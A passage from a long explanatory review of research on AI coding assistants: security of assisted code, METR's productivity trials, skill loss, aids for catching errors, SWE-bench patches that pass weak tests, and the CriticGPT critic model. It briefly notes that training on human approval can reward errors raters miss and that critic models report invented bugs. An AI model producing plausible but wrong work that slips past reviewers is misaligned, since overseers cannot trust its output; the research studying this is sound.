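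The evidence is clearest for encryption, where about half of the assisted group wrote an insecure answer, compared with 14% of the unassisted group (p = 0.017). Overall, the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person changes that group's percentages by about seven points. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for participants' experience and security training, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

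The database result also differs between the text, where 7% of the unassisted group wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, and the table of results, where 21% did. The table's figures add up with 21% but not with 7%. At 21%, the difference from the assisted group's 36% would no longer be significant.

### Confidence and trust in the assistant

Participants also rated how secure they thought their answers were. The assisted group gave higher average ratings on all five tasks, although its answers were less secure on four of them. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their code 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who wrote insecure code without it. But only about two unassisted people wrote insecure encryption code, so the pattern across all five tasks is better evidence than this gap.

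Participants' trust in the assistant was also miscalibrated. In the file task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in its ability to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. This doesn't prove that trust caused the errors, because people who know about security may both trust the assistant less and write safer code. For most tasks, participants with security experience copied less of its output. In the database task, they copied 7% of its outputs, compared with 25% for everyone else.

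Most secure answers came from people who reworked the assistant's suggestions, since 87% of these answers differed substantially from anything it had written. Few participants asked it for secure code, and only 1% of their requests mentioned security or safety.

### Why a study of C programs found little added risk

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, ran a similar comparison and found little or no added risk. They gave 58 students two weeks to complete a shopping-list program in C by writing 11 functions. Half had an assistant, also running on a Codex model, that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together and marking the security bugs, without knowing which group each submission came from.

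| Functions that compiled | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 204 | 139 |
| Severe security bugs in them | 451 | 290 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.21 | 2.09 |

On the main measure, bugs per line of code, the assisted group did slightly better, with up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line. Since small samples make such differences unreliable, the researchers tested whether they could rule out a bug rate more than 10% higher with the assistant. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% limit is a convention borrowed from medical trials, and someone who writes software for a bank might want a stricter one.

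The comparison depends on how bugs are counted. The assisted students wrote more code, which can lower the number of bugs per line without removing any bugs. Their number of severe bugs per function was about 6% higher, and their total was 56% higher, mainly because they finished more functions. The total isn't a fair measure of risk either, because somebody would eventually have to write the functions the unassisted students left out, and would probably add bugs too.

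Perry and colleagues counted the share of answers with no security mistakes. This difference in measures explains some of the disagreement between the studies, and differences in the tasks probably explain more. Students without an assistant already made about two severe bugs per C function, mostly in handling memory, so there was little good practice for the assistant to replace. In encryption, by contrast, a programmer who searches the web may find a safe library, but may stop looking if an assistant offers a bad one first.

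Perry and colleagues' C task fits this explanation, because it was the only one of their five tasks that showed no harm from the assistant. However, the assistant often answered that task in JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output directly, so it had less chance to do harm. Participants' experience explains little of the difference between the studies, since both relied mostly on students. Sandoval and colleagues' students also had two weeks and a set of basic tests, while Perry and colleagues' participants had two hours and wrote any tests themselves.

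Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted students' bugs came from. The students wrote about 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the bugs, so the suggestions were about as faulty as the students' own work. One common mistake was to store the address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name. If another part of the program later frees that memory, the list points to a name that no longer exists. Of the 24 assisted students who made this mistake, 17 first saw it in a suggestion. When a student made it first, the assistant usually then suggested it too, much as the models in the earlier tests kept using deprecated functions in old code.

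### Later evidence on security

Both studies used models from 2022. More recent research does not settle whether people write safer code with or without current assistants, but it shows that AI models still often write working code that is insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, describes a test in which researchers attacked programs written by AI models and succeeded against around half of those that worked correctly. In another test, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

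Professionals see the same problem. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) draws on interviews with 15 software engineers and observations of them doing security-related tasks with AI assistants. The assistants produced plausible code that left out security measures unless the engineers asked for them. None of this research had a group working without AI, so it can't show whether the assistants made more mistakes than the same engineers would have made alone. But a programmer who only checks that the code works is likely to miss these mistakes, as with the trust-everything code that Android developers copied from Stack Overflow.

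### Slower with AI while believing they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how long programming work takes, which is easier to measure than security. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing on those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

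| Source | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers thought afterwards that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would have taken 80 minutes with it, but the measured result implies 119 minutes. The margin of error for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction in time that the developers believed AI had given them.

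The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they couldn't tell whether AI made the tasks shorter, even though they had recorded the times that the researchers used to calculate the slowdown.

One likely reason is that each developer did a task only once, with or without AI, and so couldn't compare the two. The work may also have felt quicker because it was easier. Some developers said AI took less effort, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for replies and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of that reviewing ended in rejection.

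The slowdown applies narrowly, to developers who knew their projects extremely well and worked on large projects with high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues say people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code could still have been much faster with the same tools.

The choice of tasks may have mattered too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on LessWrong, one participant says they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant could believe that earlier models had slowed them down, but found this much harder to believe of newer ones. Given the trial's results, that impression is weak evidence about speed, but the account of which tasks they held back is useful.

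### How the 2026 follow-up changed the picture

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results were so unreliable that METR decided to redesign the experiment. In METR's (2026) raw results, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

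These figures probably understate how much AI helped. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed out of the trial. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also kept some people away. Time was also harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

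METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is therefore a result about early-2025 tools, not an estimate of AI's effect today.

One way to avoid the selection problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The pilot randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This suggests newer models can save a lot of time on some tasks, but nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

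In 2025, experienced programmers doing familiar work were wrong about whether a tool was saving them time, and that finding holds regardless of how fast today's tools are. Speed is different from correctness, but it is easier to check. A developer can time a task, whereas a silent error may go unnoticed for years. If people misjudge how long their work takes, we should not put much weight on their feeling that they would have noticed a silent error.

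### Learning a new library with AI help

A programmer who has an assistant do the work may also learn less, and so be less able to review similar code later. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as running a timer while waiting for data. The 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, used Python every week but had never used Trio.

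Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, with instructions and web search. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took, without AI, a 14-question quiz on Trio that covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

In Shen and Tamkin's first trial runs, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure participants followed the rules.

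According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01), though the paper gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved them.

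The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation. A plausible reason for it is that the typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI.

Some of those errors taught people how Trio works. For example, a Trio command that makes the program pause needs `await` in front of it. Without `await`, Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, and prints a warning. Someone who has tracked down the cause of that warning has a good chance of noticing a missing `await` in another person's code, while someone whose assistant always included it may not know that it matters.

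Unlike the people in the security and speed experiments, these participants had some idea of how the assistant had affected them. The AI group reported learning less than the other group did. Some said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding, and wished they had paid more attention to the details.

### Which ways of using the assistant preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

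| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
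| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and were nearly as quick as those who had the assistant do everything. People who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes scored lowest. They also spent the most time on the tasks, so time alone did not produce learning. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the scores.

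These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who understands a library quickly may be more inclined to ask about its concepts, and would do well on the quiz anyway. The overall difference between people with and without the assistant is much better evidence, because the study assigned the assistant at random.

### Why this matters for reviewing code

Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions that test whether a person can review an assistant's code, which requires following what the code does, noticing when it is wrong and knowing how the library is meant to work. They left out questions about writing code because an assistant or a web search can easily fix syntax errors. A programmer who has delegated the work may therefore lack the knowledge needed to review the result or similar code later.

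The experiment measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show how long the gap lasts. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it.

A larger trial in high-school mathematics had a similar result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with about a thousand students, in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48%. When the students later took an exam without the tutor, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the students with the tutor were learning more.

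Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than the chat assistant in their study, because an agent requires even less of its user, but they did not test this. Programmers who use agents could follow the pattern in the last row of the table and ask about the code until they understand it. That takes time, and they would still have to check the answers.

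## Experiments on what helps programmers spot errors in generated code

People who check an assistant's code usually have to work out for themselves where an error might be and how to expose it. Researchers have tested whether a code editor or review site can help by marking doubtful code, showing what the code does as it runs, telling people that an AI wrote it, or explaining the code. A good aid lowers the miss rate without raising the false-alarm rate much, but few of the experiments measured both.

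### Highlighting doubtful code

A code editor could mark the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong, much as word processors underline words that may be misspelled. Choosing those parts is hard. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods for doing so, using code from OpenAI's Codex model.

In one method, researchers highlighted each token, or word fragment, to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694. A language model already computes these probabilities as it writes code one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far, and then picks one.

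The other method used people's corrections. The researchers recruited nine programmers, and six of them corrected Codex's code for each task, with tests to check their work. A token's score was the share of the six who had changed it, deleted it or commented it out, and the researchers highlighted tokens that at least four had edited. They set the thresholds so that both methods marked about the same amount of code, 205 characters with the first and 203 with the second.

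The methods marked different code because a low probability often means only that the model had several good ways to continue. A programmer could name a new variable `total`, `sum` or `result`, so each name may get a low probability even though all of them work. A model can also give a high probability to a mistake. In one task, Codex's code for converting a number to base 7 added an extra "0" to every result. The probability method highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", while the edit method highlighted only the unwanted "0".

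The main experiment had 30 participants, all employees of one large technology company. Each participant worked on three tasks, one without highlights and one with each of the two kinds of highlights, and had up to 10 minutes per task.

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens people had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran into the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
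| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People were faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights (p = 0.003), but the evidence that they were faster than with no highlights is weaker (p = 0.066). The experiment gives some evidence that good highlights save time. It does not show that they help people produce correct code, because the differences in tests passed were not significant.

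Participants also seem to have ignored highlights that made no sense to them. Of the tokens chosen by the edit method, 53.5% stayed unchanged without highlights, compared with 35.3% with them. One participant called the highlights on improbable tokens "noise", and those highlights made almost no difference (76.8% of the tokens stayed unchanged without them and 73.9% with them).

The edit method had an unusual advantage in this experiment because other programmers had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen before. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on companies' records of how users edit an assistant's suggestions. But those records contain only the errors that users noticed. If most users miss an error because it looks right, the tool would learn not to highlight it, so it would be weakest on plausible but wrong code.

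Highlights also can't mark code that is missing. In the base 7 task, deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still mishandled an edge case. Three of nine participants with edit highlights submitted it in that state, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those with none. These numbers are too small to prove that the highlights made people careless, but several participants said in interviews that they took unmarked code to be correct.

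### Asking the model how confident it is

A tool could also ask the model how sure it is of its code. The model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Vasconcelos and colleagues review research that suggests caution, because a model can express certainty about a false statement. The research also found that training can improve calibration, and that a second model trained to estimate confidence often gives better calibrated estimates than the first model does. Most of this research is on language models in general, and all of it is from 2023 or earlier.

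Even perfectly calibrated confidence has limited use for finding errors. If a model gives 100 functions a confidence of 90% each, about ten are wrong, but the score doesn't show which ten or where the mistakes are. Participants in the highlighting study generally disliked a design that gave a piece of code one overall score. One pointed out that they would still have to debug anything that scored below 100%. Another said they would probably throw away low-scoring code and write their own, which would be a false alarm whenever that code was correct. A calibrated score would be more useful for deciding which of many functions to check first.

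### Showing values while the code runs

Highlights and confidence scores predict where errors are. An editor can instead show what the code does. In live programming, the editor keeps running the code and displays the values of its variables beside each line. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people judge an assistant's suggestions.

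The study had 17 participants, 15 of them students. Eight used an editor with live values. The other nine used the same editor without live values, but could run the code with a button and add commands to print any value. Everyone had 10 minutes for each of two Python tasks and could choose among five suggestions from an AI model.

In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a text and, if there was a tie, return the pair that comes first in the alphabet. None of the five suggestions handled ties correctly, a mistake that is easy to overlook. In the text "xyxyabab", for example, "xy" and "ab" both appear twice, so the correct result is "ab", but a program that keeps the first pair to reach the highest count returns "xy". Someone who sees only that result can confirm that "xy" is very common and still miss the tie, which is easier to notice when the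 counts are also shown.

Three of the nine people without live values unknowingly submitted a program with this fault. One had not run the code, and the other two had each tested only one suggestion. All eight people with live values found the fault. Five noticed the equal counts in the display, and the other three found it by reading the code or writing their own tests.

The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs with some values missing. Two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before deciding which suggestions worked, while nobody with live values did. One of the three had added a print command to each suggestion and run them all, but then forgot which ones had looked promising.

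Ferdowsi and colleagues call the failures in the letter task over-reliance and those in the dog task under-reliance. Over-reliance here is the same as a miss. Under-reliance is close to a false alarm, but these participants lost the benefit of correct code because they failed to recognize it in time, not because they rejected it.

The researchers attribute both effects to live values making code easier to check. Without live values, a programmer has to decide which values to print, add the commands, run the code and match the output to the right lines, then start again for the next suggestion. Some programmers may find this too much trouble and accept code without checking it, while others may persist but not finish.

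The numbers are very small, though. In each task, three of the nine people without live values failed, and none of the eight with them did. If live values made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five (p = 0.206). One person failed in both tasks, so the six failures came from five people.

Completion time did not differ significantly between the groups. In the letter task, the median time was almost four minutes longer with live values, but people who find a fault need extra time to fix it. When the researchers excluded people who had submitted wrong code, the group with live values was 10 seconds faster. In the dog task, people with live values reported significantly less mental effort and frustration.

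Live values show only what the program does with the input the programmer supplies. The researchers' sample text contained a tie, so the display could reveal the fault. Every value would have looked right for a text without a tie, so the programmer still has to think of an input that exposes the fault. The method also works best for small programs that can run on their own, since a large one produces too many values to read.

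### Telling programmers that an AI wrote the code

Labeling code as AI-generated doesn't show whether any particular line is correct, but it might make people check more carefully. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs to correct. GitHub Copilot, a code assistant, had written parts of each program. The researchers had worded their requests so that it would make typical mistakes, and the programs contained 12 bugs in total. For example, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers instead of fur.

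The researchers told 14 randomly chosen participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. Participants had 20 minutes per program and could use Copilot but not the web. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| Measure | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.04 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
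| Time with eyes fixed on the text, per program | 254 seconds | 207 seconds | 0.05 |
| Searches for where the code defines or uses something, per program | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 |

With 14 people and 12 bugs, each group had 168 chances to fix a bug, so the informed group fixed about 22 more. The extra effort and searching suggest that they did better because they checked more. The paper is less clear about what they paid attention to. It reports that they spent relatively more time on the code than on its comments, but concludes that they focused more on the comments, which contained the requests to Copilot.

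Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realized an AI had written the code. Participants in the 2023 ChatGPT study usually recognized the chatbot's answers, but they knew that one of the two answers came from ChatGPT. The study's timing may also matter. Timestamps in Tang and colleagues' sample data are from September and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, when fewer people would have suspected an AI.

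Every piece of code participants checked contained a bug, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A label that merely made people suspicious of everything would have looked helpful. Some participants deleted whole sections of Copilot's code and wrote their own, which would waste time if the code were correct.

One experiment suggests that labeling code as machine-written can make people more reluctant to accept it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe a 2020 study in which 37 students reviewed pull requests and accepted them slightly less often when the named author was a machine rather than a human. The supposed machine author was an automatic repair tool, so the result may not carry over to today's assistants.

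### Why a larger experiment found no effect of labels

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested whether labelling a code revision as coming from a human or an AI affected the decisions of 385 participants. The experiment copied a feature of sites such as GitHub that lets someone propose a replacement for code a reviewer has commented on, and lets others accept or reject it with one click. The researchers varied the label, the complexity of the code and whether the revision was correct, so they could measure both misses (accepting incorrect revisions) and false alarms (rejecting correct ones). The label had no statistically supported effect on either.

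The results don't necessarily conflict, because the participants had different tasks. Tang and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes to find and repair several bugs in a program, so extra searching could lead to more repairs. In the larger experiment, people made one decision about one revision, so an AI label could make someone read more carefully without changing their verdict.

The comparison groups also differed. Singh and colleagues compared code labeled as AI-written with code labeled as human-written, while Tang and colleagues compared participants who were told that AI wrote the code with participants who weren't. Of the 28 people in the earlier study, 20 had never used Copilot. By 2026, many developers had worked with AI-written code and may have formed habits that a label does not change.

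The larger experiment may also have missed a real effect. Suppose half the participants saw each label, all of them judged an incorrect revision, and about half accepted it. A difference of 13 percentage points, the size Tang and colleagues found, would then have had roughly a 70% chance of being statistically significant. The actual chance was probably lower because some participants judged correct revisions.

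Together, the experiments give little reason to rely on labels to help people catch errors when they are quickly accepting or rejecting code. They give somewhat more reason to label code for people who have time to investigate. Labels can also be useful for other reasons, such as knowing whom to ask about the code later.

### Complicated code

In the larger experiment, participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex, and there was no clear sign that this depended on the label. Because the researchers set the level of complexity themselves, this is good evidence that complexity causes people to miss errors.

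Singh and colleagues had predicted this result. They reasoned that complex code is harder to keep in mind and makes reviewers less sure of their own judgment, so reviewers become more likely to accept a suggestion they have already been shown. The experiment shows that misses increased, but not what participants were thinking. Still, the explanation fits Wen and colleagues' training experiment, in which evaluators who could not follow a program's tangled logic relied on a few simple tests.

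This suggests that teams could reduce misses by asking an assistant for shorter changes and simpler code, although the experiment did not test that. Singh and colleagues recommend that review sites show reviewers how complex a change is. Reviewers might ignore that label too, whereas simplifying the code would remove the difficulty.

### Comments and explanations

Assistants often explain their code in the surrounding text or in comments. These explanations could help readers find errors by describing what each part should do, but they could also make readers feel that the code needs no further checking.

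Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, studied whether comments affect how much of an AI's code people use. They first asked 173 programmers to try to solve a JavaScript puzzle by themselves for up to 10 minutes. In trial runs without this step, many people had copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question. Participants then received an AI-written solution, with or without AI-written comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured how much they used by comparing each person's final code with the AI's.

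The researchers had predicted that comments would increase adoption, and that the effect would be smaller for more expert programmers. Comments had a significant effect on adoption, but the effect did not depend on expertise. Adoption does not measure how often programmers miss errors, because copying a correct solution is sensible. The result does suggest that comments influence experienced programmers too.

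The best controlled evidence on detecting errors is still Kaufman, Murali and colleagues' study of assertions. Plain-English comments did not improve participants' accuracy on average, and poor comments made them more confident.

In the live programming study, one participant working on the letter task chose a suggestion whose opening comment described resolving ties alphabetically, but the code did not do this. The participant later said that reading the comments had been a key reason for choosing it. A model can easily produce such a misleading comment because the request already contains the right words, but writing code that does what the comment describes is harder.

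Comments can also work as a surface cue even when they are uninformative. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers found code with comments more readable, regardless of the comments' quality.

Participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment often looked back and forth between the code and the comments, which contained the requests to Copilot. Some said they were looking for mismatches. Comparing the two works because the comment comes from the person who wants the code. If the model wrote the comment, the comment and the code may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

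Some explanations may also make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people override more of an AI's errors when its explanations are easier to interpret. An explanation that names an input to try and the result to expect would let a programmer check the code quickly. None of these experiments tested that kind of explanation.

### How the aids compare

The table below gives the main results for each aid. Empty cells mean that the experiment did not measure the effect.

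| Aid | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting improbable tokens (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No clear effect: 3 of 10 people missed an edge case, against 2 of 11 without highlights | | No significant change |
| Highlighting tokens people had edited (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No clear effect: 3 of 9 people missed the edge case, against 2 of 11 | | About 40 seconds less per task (p = 0.066) |
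| Live values (Ferdowsi and colleagues) | 0 of 8 people submitted wrong code unknowingly, against 3 of 9 (not significant) | Nearest measure: 0 of 8 people ran out of time before judging the code, against 3 of 9 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Provenance label, repairing code (Tang and colleagues) | 42% of bugs left unfixed, against 55% | | 23% more time with eyes fixed on the text |
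| Provenance label, accepting or rejecting a revision (Singh and colleagues) | No supported effect | No supported effect | |
| Explanatory comments (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues) | No average gain in accuracy over correct and incorrect assertions together | Included in the same measure | |

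## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The experiments in the previous section mostly used short pieces of code that people judged by eye. Coding agents change existing projects, and the first check on their work is usually a test suite. Researchers have used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, to measure how much that check misses.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

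SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a real issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, that a programmer later resolved with a pull request. The benchmark works like this:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix.
2. It writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.
3. The benchmark runs the project's existing tests, along with the tests that the programmer submitted with the official fix. The agent does not see these new tests.
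4. If the patch passes, the task counts as solved.

People screened the tasks to remove tests that would reject valid solutions, but this does little about tests that are too weak. The original programmer wrote the new tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes that dozens of agents would later make.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that got through this way. Django, a framework for building websites, has an administration page with a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, but should have required permission to *add* records instead, because copying creates a new record. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet wrote code that required both permissions.

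| What the user may do | Correct behavior | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Add and change records | Button shown | Button shown |
| Add but not change | Button shown | Button hidden |
| Change but not add | Button hidden | Button hidden |
| Neither | Button hidden | Button hidden |

The patch is wrong for only one kind of user, and the tests never tried that kind.

### Stronger tests

SWE-ABS is a method for finding and closing such gaps. First, GPT-5, a language model, writes extra tests for each task based on the issue and the official fix. SWE-ABS then looks for lines of code connected to the fix that no test runs, and adds tests for those. Finally, the model writes deliberately wrong patches that pass every original test. Whenever one of these also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it.

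The first batch of extra tests caught at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the untested lines raised this count only to 198, while testing against deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if its input doesn't make that line give the wrong result.

Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the benchmark's top 30 agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 2,184, or 19.8%, failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The researchers examined 100 of the failed patches by hand; 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

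Stronger tests can also be too strict. One official fix, for the testing tool pytest, happened to shorten displayed values to 42 characters. Nothing in the issue required that, but a generated test checked for it and so would have rejected correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found overly strict tests in 53 of them, and repaired those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of all those that had passed.

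Some of the other rejections are debatable too. Twenty-five patches failed a new test that used a number as the database password, because they did not convert the password to text. The code does fail on such a password. But the issue asked for a change in how Django passes the password to another program, and it is less clear that the change had to handle passwords that aren't text.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. OpenAI had stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified because its design was flawed and models may have seen its tasks in training, and it recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict or too weak, and others had unclear or misleading instructions. Yu and colleagues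 also tried their method on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and caught a previously passing patch in 97 of them.

### What project maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, care about more than whether a patch passes tests. In March 2026, METR, which ran the speed trials described earlier, published a study of how often maintainers would accept agents' work. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025).

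Maintainers sometimes reject good work too, so METR measured a baseline by having them review 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with about 35 points without it. By the adjusted measure, roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

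The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a pull request:

- It did not solve the problem, or contained a bug.
- It broke other code in the project.
- It was poorly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

The third reason makes the study hard to compare with SWE-ABS, because a clumsy patch that works is not wrong in the way the "Save as new" patch is. METR's figures combine silent errors with problems a maintainer can see in the code, so the 24 points are not an error rate. The baseline also comes from only 47 pull requests, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks.

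METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a programmer whose pull request is rejected normally gets comments and submits a better version. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Newer models may also do better.

METR also checked whether the tests reject good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one of those issues. In this small sample, the benchmark's tests rarely rejected good patches, and their main weakness was accepting bad ones.

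### An early AI critic

If agents' patches need review comments, another AI model could supply them before a person gets involved. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out errors in Python code written by ChatGPT. They wanted to help the people who rate answers for training, since training on human approval can reward errors that the raters miss.

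Training a critic on ordinary answers is hard because nobody knows every error they contain. So the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each one, and confirm that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT.

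CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human critiques 63% of the time.

Both sets of bugs differ somewhat from what a reviewer faces in practice. People designed the inserted bugs to be hard to find, and these may not resemble the mistakes that models make. The natural errors were real, but a person had already noticed each one, so the set left out the most convincing errors.

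CriticGPT could find errors like those that caught out programmers in earlier experiments. ChatGPT's code for the file-access task from Perry and colleagues' security study checked whether the path started with the name of the permitted folder. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, and suggested a safer method.

However, the critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems, both much more often than people did. A longer list of reported problems was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one.

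Some of the human reviewers received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft, which they could edit, delete or add to. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and more thorough than those of people working alone. These reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of people working alone. So the reviewers removed some of the bugs CriticGPT had invented but left others in.

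### AI reviewers in daily use

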